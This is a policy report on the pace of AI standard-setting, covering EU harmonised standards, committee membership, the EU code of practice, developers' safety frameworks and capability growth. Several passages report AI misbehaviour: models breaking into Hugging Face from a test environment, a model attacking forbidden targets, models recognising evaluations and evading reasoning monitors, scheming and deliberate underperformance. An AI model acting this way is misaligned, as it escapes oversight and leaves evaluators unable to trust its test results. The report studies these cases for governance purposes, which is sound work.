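EN 18286 apparently went through a Formal Vote instead of taking the shortcut. Its catalogue entry, CEN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), shows that a vote on formal approval closed on 11 June 2026. The description of its scope also changed after the Enquiry, and on the shortcut route substantive changes would have waited for the next edition. The draft covered the "maintenance and improvement" of a quality management system, while the later description drops improvement and adds that the standard is primarily for providers of high-risk systems. CEN and CENELEC have said only that they approved the standard, so the Formal Vote is likely but unconfirmed.

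The Enquiry closed on 22 January and the vote closed 20 weeks later, on 11 June. If there was a shortcut, skipping both the revision and the vote could have saved at most those 20 weeks, out of a total of 41 months.

The measures have not brought the other standards out on time. EN 18286 is the only one available in the last quarter of 2026, and the small drafting group cannot be the reason, because the working group agreed on the text on the day the boards' meeting began. Under the new calendar, the logging draft was due to enter the Enquiry on 23 January 2026, but it entered on 28 May, four months late. The Commission's early check caused some of the delay to the cybersecurity standard. The Commission read the working draft in late 2025 and asked for improvements, so the group had to rewrite the text. The rewrite may save time later if the Commission can cite the finished standard without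 restrictions, which it could not do with EN 18031.

### Who writes the rules

Handing drafts to a small group made an existing dispute more urgent. CEN and CENELEC do not publish the names of JTC 21's members, and their code of conduct restricts what participants may reveal about one another. Corporate Europe Observatory therefore searched LinkedIn and other public pages, and found 143 people who said they took part or whom others described as taking part.

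Of these, 54 represented companies and 24 worked for consultancies, together 55 per cent of the total. Another 23 came from universities and think tanks, and 13 (9 per cent) came from civil society. More than half of the company representatives worked for European firms, but most of those firms had only one person on the committee, while Microsoft, IBM and Huawei had four each.

The group admits that the list is incomplete and that it could not confirm everyone's membership. The Commission told the group that more than 200 experts were involved. People who promote their work on LinkedIn may also differ from those who don't, although the group sees no reason to expect a bias.

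The Commission's account has changed. In its written answers for the investigation, it acknowledged that most participants still came from industry. In February 2026 it said that civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of the experts, citing a questionnaire that the committee's inclusiveness group had launched in March 2025. The questionnaire's results are on an internal platform, so outsiders cannot check them.

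The two counts may differ mainly in how they classify consultants. If Corporate Europe Observatory had put the 24 consultants it counted in a separate category, the companies' share would have fallen from 55 to 38 per cent. Consultants may be acting independently or on behalf of a technology company, and they do not have to declare publicly which.

The number of experts a company has on a standards committee is also an incomplete measure of its influence. National bodies cast the votes, and a multinational can join the national body of every country where it has an office. One expert told Corporate Europe Observatory of seeing people from seven countries make similar points, then realising that they "all have the same line manager". Corporate Europe Observatory also found that Microsoft employees regularly led at least three national delegations. The rules require a delegation's leader to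 present the position its national committee has agreed, but an experienced leader can still affect how hard the delegation argues for it.

The Commission defends a large role for industry because companies have much of the technical knowledge and are the main users of the standards. It also rejected the proposal to apply the conflict-of-interest rules it uses for its own expert groups, because they would exclude the companies that build AI systems. That is a fair objection to banning conflicts of interest, but it does not explain why members could not declare who pays them.

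Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration by EU institutions. On 25 November 2026, the Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, found no maladministration, according to the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026). The Commission had taken concrete steps to hold the standards bodies to account and reviews the substance of each standard before approving it, according to the summary of the decision, the European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026). She still encouraged the Commission to press the standards bodies for more openness.

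The decision covers only the Commission's conduct, because CEN and CENELEC are private organisations. It does not settle whether companies have too much influence in JTC 21, or give the public a right to see how the committee reached its decisions. The EU's Court of Justice has ruled that people must have access to approved harmonised standards, since these form part of EU law. The European Ombudsman noted during the inquiry that the court has not decided whether this also applies to agendas, minutes and lists of participants.

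More openness need not slow the work much, since publishing a list of members takes little time. Broader participation is harder to combine with speed. Giorgi said that following the meetings and gathering the unions' comments was a full-time job, and a civil society expert said it had taken nine months just to get access to the documents. A shorter comment period suits organisations that already have staff on the committee.

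### How the law's deadline moved

The high-risk duties were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026, with an extra year for AI built into products that other EU safety laws already cover. On 19 November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. Its reasons included the lack of harmonised standards and delays in appointing national authorities and the bodies that assess products.

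The proposal linked the start of the duties to the availability of standards and other support. This would have protected companies from having to comply without guidance, but it would also have given companies that wanted to postpone the duties a reason to hold up the standards committee. The adopted law, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, sets fixed dates instead. The duties apply from 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and law enforcement, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The European Parliament's research service gives 29 May 2026 as the date of adoption.

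The postponement gives providers of hiring software 16 more months to prepare, but people whom the software wrongly rejects will have to wait that much longer for the Act's protection. Existing laws against discrimination still apply. Nobody appears to have estimated how much harm the delay will allow.

Whether the standards failed or the deadline was wrong depends partly on when you start counting. The Commission allowed JTC 21 only 23 months, while CEN and CENELEC took an average of about 37 months to draft harmonised standards in 2024. EN 18286 took about as long as that average, counted from the request to its approval. Counted from the publication of the Act in July 2024, it took 23 months, the same time the Commission had allowed.

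So the April 2025 deadline was unrealistic from the start, and missing it did not by itself show that the committee had performed badly. The extension to August 2025 was hardly more realistic, since it gave the committee about two months to finish standards that had not yet been through an Enquiry.

The committee has less of an excuse for its later delays. The Act had been final for more than a year when the committee drew up its new calendar in November 2025, but the committee still missed the new dates by months. If the logging standard appears in May 2027 as forecast, it will have taken four years from the request, almost a year longer than drafting takes on average.

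One part of the process did speed up. The Commission cited EN 18286 about four months after its approval, compared with an average of 1.2 years in 2024. This is probably because officials had attended the meetings and commented on the drafts, so less of the final text surprised them. If so, early legal review saved around ten months, twice as much as skipping the Formal Vote could have saved. One standard is not enough to show that later ones will be cited as quickly.

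The remaining standards will leave companies little time to prepare. Pouget and colleagues recommended a year's notice, which for hiring software would have meant having the standards by 2 December 2026. Only EN 18286 met that date, and it was cited three months after publication. If the cybersecurity and logging standards also take three months, they would be cited in about April 2027 and at the end of August 2027. A company that sells hiring software would then have eight months to adapt its security to the cited text and three months to adapt its logs. It can start earlier from the Enquiry drafts, but may have to redo the work if the committee changes them.

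## What has been written for frontier models so far, and how quickly?

Developers, their industry association, and experts appointed by the European Commission have written most of the documents specific to frontier models. ISO, IEC and NIST have published general documents on managing AI, and the committee writing the EU's AI standards is working only on high-risk systems.

| Document | Start | Published | Who wrote it | Force | Content |
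|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 23894 | About 2018 | 2023 | ISO and IEC committee | Voluntary guidance | A process for managing AI risks |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | – | 2023 | ISO and IEC committee | Voluntary, with certification | A system for managing AI within an organisation |
| NIST AI Risk Management Framework | July 2021 | January 2023 | NIST, after public comment | Voluntary | Principles and suggested controls |
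| Developers' safety frameworks | – | From 2023 | Each developer | The developer's own promise | Danger levels and the safeguards for each |
| Frontier Model Forum reports | – | From 2024 | Industry association | Advice | What a safety framework should contain |
| EU code of practice | September 2024 | July 2025 | Independent experts | Voluntary way to show compliance with a binding law | Duties to assess, decide and report |

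### The general documents of 2023

ISO/IEC 23894 applies ISO's general risk management standard, ISO 31000, to AI. It describes how to identify, analyse and treat risks but sets no requirements. According to ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), Chris Meserole, who heads the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers, said the standard took four to five years to develop, which was far too long. The forum's members write their own safety frameworks, so he has some interest in faster, industry-led documents. But the dates support his view, because the standard appeared in February 2023, just over two months after ChatGPT, and the committee had done nearly all its work before the public had used a general-purpose chatbot.

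ISO/IEC 42001 is the management standard that the Commission found unsuitable for the AI Act. An auditor can certify a company against it, but it has few requirements for how an AI system should behave. In *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) compared how several documents treat hallucination, in which a model presents something false as fact. Neither ISO/IEC 42001 nor ISO/IEC 23894 mentions it. The closest clause in ISO/IEC 42001 requires an organisation to define and document how it checks its systems.

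NIST's framework took about 18 months from the first request for comments. NIST later added a generative AI profile that lists hallucination as a risk and recommends ways to measure and reduce it. Trout and colleagues expect American courts to rely on this framework more than on ISO/IEC 42001, as they do with NIST's cybersecurity framework, probably because it is free and comes from a government agency.

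A private standard called AIUC-1 goes further by prescribing particular safeguards against hallucination, requiring systems to pass outside tests, and changing every quarter. Three of the report's authors, including the lead author, work for the company that owns it. AIUC-1 is meant for businesses that build or use AI agents and has no controls for the developer of the underlying model.

### Developers' own safety frameworks

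A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which dangerous abilities it will test its models for and what it will do if it finds them. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, and other companies followed, many after a May 2024 summit in Seoul where developers promised governments they would write one. The Frontier Model Forum described the usual components of a framework in November 2024 and began a series of technical reports in April 2025. The reports help companies use similar terms but are not binding.

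*Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues, 2025) compares five of these frameworks with ISO 31000, ISO/IEC 23894 and related standards, using the 2025 versions from Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Meta. Marta Ziosi, of the University of Oxford, also helped lead the drafting of the EU code.

In a risk management standard, the level of risk depends on how likely a harm is and how severe it would be. Aviation, for example, allows less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. The developers' thresholds instead mostly describe what a model can do. A company might set one at the point where its model could help someone with basic scientific training make a biological weapon.

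The frameworks seldom explain why a threshold lies where it does, or how much more likely an attack becomes once a model crosses it. It is also unclear whether a "high" level for cyberattacks is as dangerous as a "high" level for biological weapons. Most frameworks focus on a fixed list of risks and have no thorough method for finding new ones. They also rarely explain how the company combines different test results into a judgement of risk. Ziosi and colleagues note that companies may do some of this internally without publishing it.

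The international standards would require a developer to justify its choices, but they contain little specific to frontier models. They usually begin with a product's intended use, which is hard to define for a model that may write a poem for one customer and control a laboratory for another. The frameworks contain several practices that the general standards lack or rarely mention. Microsoft, for instance, looks for early signs of a dangerous ability and assesses the model more deeply if it finds them. Other frameworks include outside testing, channels for reporting serious incidents, or staged release.

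### What the EU code requires

The EU code of practice combines some of the standards' rigour with the practices developers had already tried. Drafting began on 30 September 2024 with nearly 1,000 participants, according to Agence Europe's *EU AI Office launches work on its code of practice for AI models*. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* gives the publication date as 10 July 2025. That was about ten weeks after the AI Act's deadline, but three weeks before the legal duties began to apply.

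The drafters had advantages over the committee on high-risk systems. The Act was already final when they started, and they could borrow from the developers' frameworks. Participants commented on the drafts, but the experts who chaired the working groups decided the final text, and no national standards body voted on it.

The safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out ten commitments for companies that sign it. The chapter applies only to the most advanced models, which the EU AI Act classes as having "systemic risk".

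Before releasing such a model, a company must assess at least four risks:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks
- large-scale cyberattacks
- manipulation of large populations or important decision-makers
- people losing the ability to direct or shut down the model.

The company must also search for other risks that could be systemic. For each risk, it writes scenarios, tests the model, and estimates the probability and severity of harm. Testers must try to bring out the model's full abilities, for example by giving it the tools a likely attacker would have. They must also guard against the model deliberately performing badly because it has detected the test. The code suggests that testers need at least 20 working days for most risks. Independent evaluators must test the model too, unless the model is no riskier than one already assessed or the company has searched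 for qualified evaluators and found none.

The company then decides whether the risks are acceptable. It must already have defined measurable levels of risk, including at least one that the model has not reached, and it must leave a safety margin. If the risks are too high, it has to hold back, restrict or withdraw the model as necessary, add safeguards, and repeat the assessment.

By the release date, the company sends a report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. The report must justify the decision and include all relevant test results, with at least five randomly chosen samples from each test. The AI Office may accept an interim report and allow up to 15 more working days for the rest. The company normally updates the report on its most capable models at least every six months.

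Serious incidents have separate reporting deadlines, counted from when the company learns that its model was involved. It has two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm.

The security rules are as specific as those in many technical standards. A company must protect an unreleased model against attackers that include a group comparable to ten experienced cybersecurity professionals spending several months and up to €1 million on the attack. The code lists measures such as encryption and regular checks on who has access, but a company may replace a listed measure with another that achieves the same purpose.

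### What the code leaves to the company

The code lets each company decide how much risk is acceptable. Suppose two companies have models that can break into a small firm's network without help but cannot shut down a power grid. The company that set its limit at breaking into the network has to add safeguards before it can release its model, while the company that set its limit at shutting down the grid can go ahead with the safeguards it has. Both follow the code unless the AI Office rejects the second company's justification. Companies can also give their estimate of risk as a single word, such as "moderate", so the AI Office may have trouble comparing their reports.

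Many of the code's duties depend on the terms "appropriate" and "state of the art". The code defines the state of the art as the forefront of research, governance and technology, beyond best practice, so a company has to improve its tests as testing methods improve, even if nobody revises the code. But abstract terms give users and auditors little guidance, as Trout and colleagues point out about standards in general.

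Some of the work of interpreting the text has therefore come after publication. The signatories have a taskforce, chaired by the AI Office, to help them apply the code consistently. In October 2026, more than 15 months after the code appeared, the European Commission published *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, a report on how to interpret one of the code's ten commitments. It covers who inside a company should manage, monitor and check systemic risk, and includes a detailed checklist for assigning those responsibilities.

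### What following the code is worth in law

The European Commission accepts the code as an adequate way to show compliance and promises signatories less paperwork and more legal certainty. But following the code does not bring a presumption of conformity, which the Commission says is unique to harmonised standards. The code states that following it is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance, so the AI Office may still find that a signatory has broken the law.

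Signing is voluntary. The Commission lists 21 organisations that have signed the full code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI has signed only the safety chapter. Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba are not on the list. Companies that offer such models in the EU without signing must still comply with the Act and show their compliance in some other way.

Developers cannot yet get that presumption, because by October 2026 the Commission had not requested standards for their models. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU's wait-and-see approach leaves standards for AI models up in the air*, reported that the Commission wanted to test the code first, which could leave companies without legal certainty until at least 2030. Waiting could let a future committee see which parts of the code worked, but it also means the committee will start later.

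### Formal work on testing and agents

In the United States, NIST is trying to give standards committees a better starting point through its "zero drafts" project. It collects public comments, writes a detailed proposal, and submits it to a standards body. The committee can still change the text and must take it through the usual approval process.

NIST's page on the project dates from March 2025. The more advanced of the two drafts covers public documentation for models and datasets. NIST released the first full version in July 2026 and took comments until 16 September. NIST published an outline of the other draft, on testing, on 29 July 2025, according to Akin Gump's *NIST Releases and Seeks Comments on Outline for AI Testing, Evaluation, Verification* (2025), and a year later its project page still listed only an outline.

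The documentation draft took about 16 months to reach a first full version, and the formal process is still to come. That process may be shorter if the committee finds most disagreements already settled, but NIST has not yet shown that this will happen.

NIST intends the testing draft as a general framework for planning tests and does not plan to focus on specific methods, so the draft will not show a developer how to measure whether a model can, for example, design a virus. NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), a separate draft released in August, is similarly flexible. It gives organisations a four-stage method for building their own assessments, according to ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026).

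Work on standards for AI agents, which can take actions for a user, is at an earlier stage. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, NIST's institute for advanced AI, launched an initiative on agents in early 2026. NIST's *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation* lists secure operation and the ability of agents to work together among the initiative's aims. According to ANSI's *NIST Launches AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026), the center plans to support industry-led standards and open-source protocols, and to research agents' security and identity.

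ISO and IEC also have a series on testing AI, ISO/IEC 42119. It includes projects on red teaming, in which testers try to make a system fail, and on assessing generative AI. These projects could supply methods for a frontier standard, but they do not specify which results should stop a release.

### Laws that refer to standards still to be written

California's frontier AI law, SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It requires large frontier developers to publish and follow a safety framework. The framework must describe how the developer incorporates national and international standards and "industry-consensus best practices", but the law does not name any specific standards or practices.

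A developer could cite ISO/IEC 42001 or the NIST framework, which set no limit on dangerous abilities, or reports written by the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' own association. The law's reference to standards therefore adds little to safety for now, although a better standard could come into use without the legislature amending the law.

Signatories to the EU code may similarly be able to rely on international standards, as far as those cover the code's provisions. ISO/IEC 23894 could help with the general risk process, but not with testing for loss of control or reporting a stolen model.

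### Whether the fast documents are enough

The case for the fast documents rests mainly on the EU code. It took nine months, compared with four to five years for ISO/IEC 23894, and most of the leading Western developers have signed its safety chapter. A law with penalties also backs the code. Since 2 August 2026, the AI Office has been able to demand information, evaluate models, order changes and impose fines, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), a report for the Chinese business news outlet Yicai.

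The AI Office has started to use these powers. On 24 August it sent its first formal requests for information, with extra questions for providers of the most advanced models (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). In November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more details about recent safety incidents and how they had changed their practices (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). At that point, an ISO committee that had started when work on the code began would still have had up to ten months left under the new 36-month limit.

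The main objection is that developers write, interpret and can change their own rules. This is a serious problem where a safety framework is the only protection. OpenAI's framework of April 2025, for example, lets the company adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. SB 53 makes such changes more visible by requiring large developers to publish any materially changed framework, with their reasons, within 30 days, but developers can still lower their own thresholds.

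The objection is weaker against the EU code. Signatories cannot rewrite its commitments, and they must send the AI Office every update to their frameworks within five working days, with a record of what changed and why. But they choose their own risk levels, and much of the evidence comes from their own tests.

Checking that evidence may be harder than writing the rules. Three civil society groups, joined by two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell, argue in an open letter that the most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves. They ask the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about computing power and test results. Stan (2026) put the evaluation unit's staff at 36 in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*.

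After an incident in July 2026, OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face from outside their test environment. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of it from a company blog post. Under the code, a signatory has five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach. His complaint does not prove that OpenAI missed that deadline, because the company could have published the post first and still reported on time. Either way, the AI Office depends on the company both to recognise a serious incident and to report it.

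A consensus standard might not remove that dependence, since it could let developers check their own evidence, as UL 4600 does. But it could add a common way to run a test and a common threshold for failing it, both agreed with people who do not work for the developers. The AI Office could then compare a developer's threshold with the agreed one and reject it if it is too weak. Agreeing on a threshold may be hard, though, as the EU's draft risk management standard for high-risk AI does not set one.

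## Would a frontier AI standard still fit the technology when it appeared?

A common test and threshold would help the AI Office only if they still suited the models on sale when a committee agreed on them. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, publishes the best-known measure of how fast models are improving. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and gives models the same tasks. A model's time horizon is how long people take to do the tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the time horizon of the leading models doubles about every 3.6 months.

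Over a project of t months, the horizon therefore grows by a factor of

2^(t/3.6).

ISO now gives a project 36 months to reach its final vote, which is long enough for ten doublings, or a 1,024-fold increase. The EU code of practice took nine months, long enough for two and a half doublings, or about a sixfold increase. The last column of the table uses a slower pace of one doubling every seven months, which METR (2026) gives for 2019 to 2025.

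| Length of project | Example | Doublings at 3.6 months | Growth at 3.6 months | Growth at 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 months | EU code of practice | 2.5 | About 6 times | About 2.4 times |
| 23 months | UL 4600 | 6.4 | About 84 times | About 10 times |
| 36 months | ISO's limit for the final vote | 10 | About 1,000 times | About 35 times |

At the faster pace, if the best models could do a day's work when an ISO committee first met, the best models at the time of the final vote could do about four years' work.

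### Why this is not a forecast

The pace has changed before and may change again. *METR Time Horizons*, an analysis from early 2026, predicted that progress would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) took up a sizable share of spending on computing. By November 2026 METR's figures showed no slowdown. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, expected the longest horizon to reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. By March a new model had already reached about 12 hours, and she considered her forecast much too conservative (Cotra 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). Specialists can misjudge even one year of progress, so there is little reason to trust a three-year extrapolation.

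The historical doubling time is fairly reliable. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), a pseudonymous analyst, ErnestScribbler, reworked METR's data in several ways, and the doubling time always changed by less than 10 per cent. A 10 per cent error would still put growth over 36 months between about 550 and 2,200 times. The horizons themselves are less certain, and could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

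The same proportional increase in task length can also bring a small or a large increase in difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, and found that tasks that take people two minutes were almost as hard for the systems as tasks that take people 30. Progressing from three-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks was therefore much easier than progressing from 30-minute tasks to five-hour tasks, although both are tenfold increases.

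Ordinary work is harder for models than METR's tasks. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons estimated from benchmark scores with data OpenAI and Google published on work inside the companies. At a success rate of 80 per cent, the estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, or 18 months at METR's pace. If the lag stayed at 18 months, models would reach today's estimated horizons on ordinary work halfway through an ISO project, but Naam finds the gap is growing.

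Other evidence supports this. The research organisation Epoch AI found that progress had sped up mainly in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer. Epoch also tested six models, including the two that lead its capabilities index, on real tasks from its own work. As Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

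The length of a task also does not measure its danger. Rewriting a large program may take months and harm nobody, while a single answer to someone trying to grow a pathogen could contribute to a disaster. Risk also depends on who can use the model, what it can control and which safeguards it has. A 1,000-fold increase in horizon does not make a model 1,000 times as dangerous, but it does mean that a committee could start drafting a standard for one kind of model and publish it when models are very different. Some clauses would remain much more useful than others.

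### Which clauses would last

The useful lives in this table are rough estimates from the cases below.

| Content | Example | What makes it out of date | Useful life |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duties to report incidents, keep records, secure the model and name responsible people | The EU code's five-day deadline for reporting a serious cybersecurity breach | New kinds of harm, if the clause lists kinds | Ten years or more |
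| Procedures for assessing risk | The EU code's sequence of scenarios, tests and estimates of harm | New ways of building or using AI | Five to ten years |
| Test methods | METR's task suite of March 2025 | Models that complete nearly every task | One to two years |
| Capability thresholds and required safeguards | Anthropic's threshold for AI-accelerated research | Models that cross the threshold, or attacks that defeat the safeguard | A few months to two years |

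A duty to report a death within ten days does not depend on how the model works, but the wording of a reporting rule still matters. Trout and colleagues describe how the worst incidents grew from invented refund policies in 2022 to lawsuits over deaths in 2025. A clause written in 2022 would have covered those deaths if it applied to any serious harm, but not if it listed only the errors chatbots were then making. For severe incidents, they propose compulsory disclosure like that required of American listed companies after cyberattacks. For the rest, they suggest a voluntary, anonymous database modelled on NASA's for aviation. Both precedents come from outside AI, which suggests that reporting rules can survive a change of technology.

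Security clauses last longer when they describe the attacker instead of the defence. The EU code requires protection against a group comparable to ten professionals with up to €1 million. Such a group can now attempt more than it could when the code came out in 2025. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), the safety document for its newest models, rates both "Critical" for cybersecurity, according to the extracts in Mowshowitz (2026), *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. As attackers' tools improve, developers must do more to comply with the code's clause even if its wording stays the same, whereas a list of approved defences could not be updated until the next edition.

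Procedures for assessing risk also age slowly. The advice in ISO/IEC 23894 mostly predates ChatGPT but still makes sense, partly because it is so general that few developments could contradict it.

Thresholds go out of date much faster. In *Towards Frontier Safety Policies 'Plus'*, Pistillo (2025) points out that OpenAI's first framework, from December 2023, did not cover scheming, in which a model secretly pursues its own aims. By the time he wrote, 13 months later, testers had seen signs of scheming in OpenAI's models.

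Anthropic's July 2026 policy includes a threshold for when AI has dramatically accelerated progress. As Cotra (2026) paraphrases it in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Anthropic meets the threshold if it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and automation is a plausible cause. On 6 November, Cotra argued that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. Four days later, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed. The threshold had been in force for about four months, and an ISO committee that had started work on the same threshold in July would have had 32 months left.

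### A test that wore out in a year

METR published its task suite in March 2025. By January 2026 the best models were completing so much of it that METR had to add longer tasks. These take people so long that METR had timed someone doing only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and had estimated how long the others would take.

In early March, Cotra described the suite as already nearly saturated, even with the additions, meaning that the best models passed almost everything. METR estimated the horizon of the newest model, Claude Opus 4.6, at about 12 hours, but with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. That range spans about 3.6 doublings, or 13 months of progress at the current pace, so the suite could barely have distinguished the model from one a year more advanced. In November, METR introduced far longer tasks and more open-ended ones.

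Most AI tests saturate within years or even months, according to *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025). OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports that the model, released in 2026, scored 98 per cent on the hardest tier of a mathematics test and 100 per cent on ExploitBench, a cybersecurity test.

A saturated test can still be of some use in a standard. If a clause requires extra safeguards for any model that scores above 80 per cent on a hacking test, it still applies when every new model scores 100. But a regulator can no longer use the score to judge whether this year's model is more dangerous than last year's, or whether last year's safeguards are still enough.

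Tests of safeguards have a different weakness, because developers can change the safeguards from one week to the next. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) gives an example. The organisation, which studies biological risks, received early access on 26 October and asked the model for help evading the screening meant to stop dangerous biological orders. With OpenAI's separate biological filters off, an early variant rarely refused. OpenAI then supplied an updated variant that refused every time. Variants with the full safeguards had refused throughout. A certificate that named only "GPT-6.2 Astra" would therefore not have shown which variant and safeguards SecureBio tested. A clause requiring testers to record both would stay useful much longer than the test itself.

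### From a test score to a chance of harm

Even with better tests, there would be no accepted way to turn a test result into a probability of serious harm. The committee on collaborative robots could press a plunger against volunteers until it hurt, and an engineer can use maintenance records to estimate how often a valve sticks. There are no such records for AI catastrophes, and nobody can stage them to measure how likely they are.

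Suppose a trial shows that beginners complete a difficult laboratory step 40 per cent of the time with a model's help and 20 per cent without it. The expected number of successful attacks a year is

n × 0.4 × q,

where n is the number of people who try and q is the chance that everything else goes right for them, including getting past the safeguards. If n could be anything from 1 to 100, and q anything from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10, the answer lies between one attack in 2,500 years and four a year. The trial has measured one factor, which the model doubles, and left the other two uncertain by a combined factor of 10,000. A committee could agree on exactly how to run the trial and still have no basis for saying which score is safe.

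A good result is also hard to interpret. After its models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI built a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task attacks targets it isn't allowed to. An older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did so 48 per cent of the time without its production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra never did. That is a large improvement, but zero violations in, say, 300 runs would show only that the true rate was probably below 1 per cent, which could still mean thousands of violations in a million tasks.

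Even that limit assumes that the model behaves the same way outside the test. In the system card, OpenAI reports that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising that it was being evaluated than GPT-6 Astra did. In some tests, the new model was also better at evading monitors that read its written reasoning. Mowshowitz expects future versions always to recognise a test unless OpenAI changes its approach. He also expects evaluations to become more misleading over time, so similar scores from successive models would suggest that developers are losing ground.

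When a model shows signs of knowing it is being tested, a tester cannot tell from the score whether that awareness improved its behaviour, and reading the model's reasoning is becoming a less reliable way to check. A saturated test is easy to spot because every model scores 100, but a test that models recognise can keep producing reassuring scores after it has failed.

METR is also finding capabilities harder to measure as it moves to tasks without a checkable answer. It asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Scoring such work takes expert judgement, which is slow and may differ between laboratories.

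Inside access is of limited help. Anthropic gave METR internal data to judge how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that much of the confidential evidence had several plausible interpretations. Anthropic then redacted most of what METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. A standards committee that includes those developers would probably never see such evidence.

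### What should standards bodies write now?

Roberts and Ziosi interviewed 50 experts about standards for fairness in large language models, including people who write standards, people who use them and people at rival organisations. They conclude that bodies such as ISO should write high-level standards on "trailing-edge" problems, which are already well understood. They would have industry consortia and government AI institutes handle the "leading edge", including detailed test methods, in partnership with those bodies.

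They contrast advanced AI with older products such as the shipping container, which someone can build and test from a standard that gives its dimensions and performance. A standard for advanced AI needs another layer beneath it, such as a benchmark, which a slow committee is poorly suited to write. Interviewees also expected certificates for individual models to lose value soon after issue, because the models keep changing, and thought certifying the organisation might work better. METR's suite and Anthropic's threshold were both short-lived, which supports this advice.

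Updating the detailed tests separately from the ISO standard has two weaknesses. First, whoever updates the tests also decides how strict they are. If that is a consortium of developers, companies would write the tests they have to pass, under a standard that carries ISO's name. Second, faster updates alone would not keep the tests current, because time horizons would grow by a factor of about 1.8 even between the quarterly editions of AIUC-1, a private standard.

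Other writers want standards bodies involved earlier, before companies settle on their own practices. Pistillo proposes that ISO, NIST or a similar body agree on a list of "precursory capabilities", the smaller abilities a model needs before it can do something catastrophic. For instance, a model that cannot find flaws in software cannot run a large cyberattack by itself. Developers' safety policies would then refer to the shared list instead of phrases such as "meaningfully improved assistance", which each company can interpret differently. He suggests that the Frontier Model Forum could start the work while the formal process catches up. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (Faveri, Shank and colleagues, 2025) also includes early standards for definitions and measurement among its lessons from nanotechnology, environmental data, telecommunications and the web.

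Practice is forming outside the standards committees. Roberts and Ziosi heard that OpenAI and several other developers were largely absent from the committees, and that documents from consortia and government institutes already work much like standards. But an early list of warning signs could be out of date by the time it was published. OpenAI has already given two models its "Critical" rating for cybersecurity, so a list for that ability would mostly describe what has happened. A list for biology would have more time to be useful, because the same models have only reached "High" there.

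The case for starting early is stronger for definitions and reporting rules than for tests. METR leaves failed human attempts out of its task timings. When ErnestScribbler accounted for them, the models' time horizons rose by 28 to 47 per cent. Two laboratories that handled those attempts differently could therefore report different horizons for the same model. A committee could settle a convention like this once, and it would remain useful through many sets of tasks.

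Process standards are the other long-lived option. They set requirements for how a company identifies risks, tests its models, makes decisions and keeps records, but allow the specific methods to change. The obvious objection is that an unsafe developer could write the scenarios, choose easy tests, record a "moderate" risk and release the model, all while complying on paper. Critics of the software rules in IEC 61508 make much the same complaint.

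Defenders of process standards can reply that a record gives outsiders something to check. If a company's files show that a model failed a test on 3 March and went on sale on 10 March with no new safeguard, an inspector can question the release without a theory of AI risk. An executive who signed a false statement can also face consequences that a vague corporate promise would not bring. Records therefore help against carelessness and broken promises, but they do little about a developer that sets itself an easy threshold and meets it honestly. To stop that developer, someone has to decide which results forbid a release, and a process standard leaves that decision open.

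### How far a study of fairness applies to catastrophe

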